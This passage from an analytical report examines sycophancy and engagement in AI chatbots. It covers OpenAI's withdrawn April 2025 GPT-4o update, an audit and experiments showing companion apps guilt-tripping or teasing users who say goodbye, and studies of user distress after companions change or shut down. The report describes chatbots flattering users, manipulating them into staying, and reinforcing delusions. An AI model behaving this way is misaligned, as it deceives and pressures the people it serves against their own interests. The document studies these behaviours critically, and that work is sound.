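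### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI explained it twice. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests with small groups of users. Users preferred a version that employees called HH. Four employees told the *Times* that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

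The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tested HH by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of that team said HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

Users complained almost immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

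In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company admitted that it had put users' positive reactions ahead of its testers' doubts and called this the wrong decision.

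OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review.

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but that version, a March update known as GG, was among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. According to the *Times*, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore removed the worst version but didn't return users to one that OpenAI considered free of the problem.

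This is strong evidence that OpenAI optimized for user approval, because the company admitted it, but much weaker evidence of harm. HH was available for at most five or six days, so it can't by itself explain crises that lasted for weeks. Altman and other executives had already begun receiving emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. GG or an earlier version may have contributed to those cases, but nobody has published a comparison of users' health under different versions. OpenAI's A/B test assigned users to versions, but the results it has described cover ratings and usage, not well-being.

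### Usage targets and OpenAI's stated aims

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions that day.

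Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees who said Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The target is consistent with OpenAI's statement about time. Someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes every day adds seven to the week's daily counts, while someone who uses it for an hour on two days adds two, despite spending more than three times as long on it. OpenAI could also reach the target by attracting new users. But return visits are a form of engagement too, so "we don't optimize for time spent" is a narrower claim than "we don't optimize for engagement".

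Return visits are also a poor measure of usefulness. Daily user counts don't distinguish a programmer who comes back every morning because ChatGPT fixes bugs from a lonely user who has tried and failed to stop. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask users whether they wanted to come back, or check whether people who returned more often were doing better in the rest of their lives.

The published record is more consistent with OpenAI balancing safety against growth than with it ignoring either. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5, and many users disliked the change. By mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company began letting users choose a friendlier personality.

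### Subpoenas and lawsuits

State investigators have since asked for internal records that could settle some of these questions. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. A subpoena gives investigators access to records but doesn't make the documents public.

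The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make all three claims. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. These are allegations, and OpenAI points to its safeguards. Even if a document proved that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win trust this way, the states would still have to show that the design injured anyone.

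### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Outsiders can examine some design choices without internal records. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

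In the audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers labelled a reply manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or described holding them back by force.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
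|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37.4% is 374 of 1,000 replies and excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Across all six apps, it would be 31%. The abstract gives the 37% alongside a total of 1,200 "real farewells", which is misleading because the percentage covers only 1,000 replies and no real user wrote the goodbyes.

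The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Friends say this too, and the audit did not compare the apps' replies with people's. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character who grabs the user's arm may be acting in keeping with its role, so the differences between apps could partly reflect which characters are popular on each.

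De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative goodbyes in Flourish, and they reasonably take this as a sign that such goodbyes are not inevitable. They also suggest that the app's focus on wellness explains the result, but one app can't establish that, because Flourish differs from the others in many ways.

### How long people then stay

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the regression linking romantic messages to longer conversations in harmed users' logs.

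| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and friendly | 16 | 0.23 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim of a 14-fold increase refers to messages sent after the hint, and the figure is so large because people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. Time increased by 82 seconds.

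Participants who sent more messages weren't necessarily enjoying themselves, though a company that counts messages would record their replies as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a chatbot's manipulative goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite. One asked whether the chatbot was threatening them.

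In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. It made participants more curious but did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing, so it is unlikely that they stayed longer because they liked the chatbot more.

Another 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated it. The needy reply and the arm-grabbing reply made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop those two replies and keep the hint, which kept people talking longest.

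These experiments show that wording can delay an exit, but they did not test for lasting harm. The delay also accounts for little of total use. Someone who said goodbye once a day and stayed 82 seconds longer each time would spend about eight extra hours a year on the app, roughly what a typical Character.AI user spends in four days. Participants encountered the tactic only once, so the experiments do not show whether repeated exposure would make it stronger or teach people to ignore it.

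### Why outsiders seldom prove intent

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, but they also say it is unknown how the replies arise. At least four explanations fit the audit:

- a developer wrote an instruction to delay users who try to leave;
- the company trained the model on ratings or session length, and clingy replies scored well;
- the model learned from fiction and real conversations in which people protest when someone leaves;
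- a user wrote a possessive character, and the model played it.

Only the first requires anyone to have planned the behaviour. The text of the reply would be the same in each case.

If a companion app runs on a model that anyone can download, outside researchers could narrow down the explanations by sending the same goodbyes to the unmodified model, which the audit did not do. If the app gave manipulative replies 57% of the time and the original model 5%, the company's training, instructions or characters would have to account for most of the difference. Testing a plain character that the researchers wrote themselves would help rule out the company's characters as the cause. Even if researchers identified the design choice responsible, they would not know why the company made it.

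Evidence of motive usually has to come from documents or from people who were present when decisions were made. Foreseeing a harm is also different from intending it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff debated emotional manipulation in 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology and some of its users were falling in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." If so, people at OpenAI knew of the risk years before the GPT-4o update. That doesn't show that they wanted users to become attached, and the company later barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

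A regulator may not need to prove that a company meant its app to pressure people who try to leave. If the company learns that the app does this and doesn't change it, the decision to keep the behaviour is easier to document than how the behaviour arose. Researchers can help by sending the company their results, recording the date and repeating the test a few months later.

### When a companion suddenly changes

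Outsiders can treat a sudden product change as something close to an experiment, because the company rather than the users chooses the date. If distress rises right after the change, users' own circumstances are less likely to explain it than they would be in an ordinary survey.

Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without warning. The app still worked, but users felt that their companion had become someone else, mourned it, and had worse mental health afterwards, according to research summarised in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). When another app, Soulmate, shut down with about a week's notice, most of the 58 users in a study by Banks described a complicated loss, often calling it a death. Many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

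OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, brought it back after protests, and set its final retirement for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, and estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% referred to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the total would be 900,000.

Do and colleagues looked for a pattern across many such events. They compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to message limits. For 19 of them, they collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the products, covering the 90 days before each change and the two weeks after it. Software classified the posts for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list scored expressions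 of grief. In simplified form, their model of each daily series is

expected level = baseline + earlier trend + changes in control communities + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The control communities were Reddit forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which should reflect events that affect everybody. The jump is the main result.

| Type of expression | Average jump in odds | 95% interval |
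|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The interval for suicidal thoughts includes zero, but the researchers kept the result because they judged its direction probably right. Their rule allows about 5% of kept results to point the wrong way. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average jump. The rise in stress seemed to fade fast enough to disappear in about two weeks, though that estimate is also uncertain.

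Changes that took away something users relied on for the relationship, such as a model or a type of conversation, had larger effects. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger after these events than after others (interval 10% to 91%). Loneliness jumped more when users got no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. But grief-related language became more positive after the changes that disrupted relationships most, which doesn't fit a simple account of grief.

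The main reason for caution is the classifiers, which judge posts by word patterns learned from forums such as one for suicidal people. They were about 90% accurate in earlier tests. At that accuracy, if only 1% of posts were suicidal, false alarms would far outnumber real cases, as they could in OpenAI's weekly rates. After a shutdown, people write that a company "killed" their companion or that they can't go on without it. Such wording could raise the count even if nobody became suicidal, and comparison with a forum about films would not correct for it. Hand-checking a few hundred flagged posts from before and after each event would show how much of the rise is real.

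The study also averages over posts rather than people, so a few distressed users who post all day can move the average, and a controversy may attract people who had never posted before. Finally, the researchers included a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access altogether. They acknowledge that this tilts the sample towards changes that upset people.

Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety or regulatory reason, so even a justified restriction can distress the people it is meant to protect. A company could reduce that risk by warning users in advance. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. The Reddit data did not show a larger immediate jump after unannounced changes, but 19 events are too few to rule one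 out.

### Whom long-term users hold responsible

Posts on Reddit seldom explain whom people blame. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults in November 2025. The participants had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The researchers recruited them through Reddit communities and did not pay them.

Participants mostly blamed companies for what the product did unprompted. One said a companion used to work through emotions began expressing a sexual fetish and kept bringing it up for weeks. Several also blamed safety features. When ChatGPT switched one user to a more cautious mode during an emotional conversation, the user felt punished for having a feeling. Some who complained to companies said staff suggested the users had caused the behaviour themselves.

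Participants held themselves responsible for controlling their use. Some reminded themselves that they were talking to a language model or kept role-play separate from the rest of their lives. Awareness didn't always help. One participant called their emotional dependence on ChatGPT their biggest concern but still described GPT-5 as "horrible" because it lacked GPT-4o's warmth.

Few wanted either a ban or no rules at all. One accepted intervention in conversations about suicide but objected to safeguards that remove a companion's personality. Some supported age checks in principle but distrusted the methods, and one who worked with teenagers expected them to get around any check.

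Some participants inferred intent from the product's behaviour. One had found that a chatbot would refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth, and concluded that the developers must know. Researchers could check the pattern by repeating many requests and counting the refusals, but they would need other evidence to show that the developers knew. Another participant thought that OpenAI had presented a cost-cutting decision as concern for users' welfare. Eom and colleagues treated such accounts as authoritative descriptions of experience and did not try to verify them, so the interviews are evidence of whom users blame but can't establish who is at fault. Everyone they interviewed had kept using companions, and people who quit after a bad experience might blame the companies more.

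### Distress can mean dependence, loss or both

When GPT-4o disappeared in August 2025, one of these participants felt as if the companion were "being ripped out of my arms". Such distress doesn't prove emotional dependence, since people also grieve for a friend who moves away or a therapist who retires. Nor does it establish that the chatbot had displaced other people or was hard to stop using.

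Distress after a user stops can even be a sign that the product was helping. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient feels worse after stopping a drug. The drug may have been controlling an illness that has now returned, or the body may be reacting to the drug's absence. To tell which, doctors need to know how the patient felt before starting the drug. Suppose researchers measured a user's loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 before, during and after use.

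| Explanation (all figures invented) | Before first use | While using | Two weeks after removal | A year after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had relieved loneliness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The user grieved, then recovered | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The chatbot had displaced friends | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Loneliness rises by half a point after removal in every row, so a study that began shortly before the removal and ended two weeks later could not distinguish between the rows. One person can also fit more than one row, for example by losing both a real comfort and the habit of calling friends.

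Even the full pattern would need support from other evidence. A lasting rise in loneliness could come from a divorce in the same year, so researchers would also have to ask users how often they saw friends before and after they began using the chatbot, and whether they had tried to cut down. Donated chat logs could show when use was heavy. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement a month ahead, so researchers had time to survey users beforehand, though users would have had to recall how lonely they were before they ever used ChatGPT. A company could produce much better evidence by retiring a model for a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the rest, and letting outsiders survey both halves.
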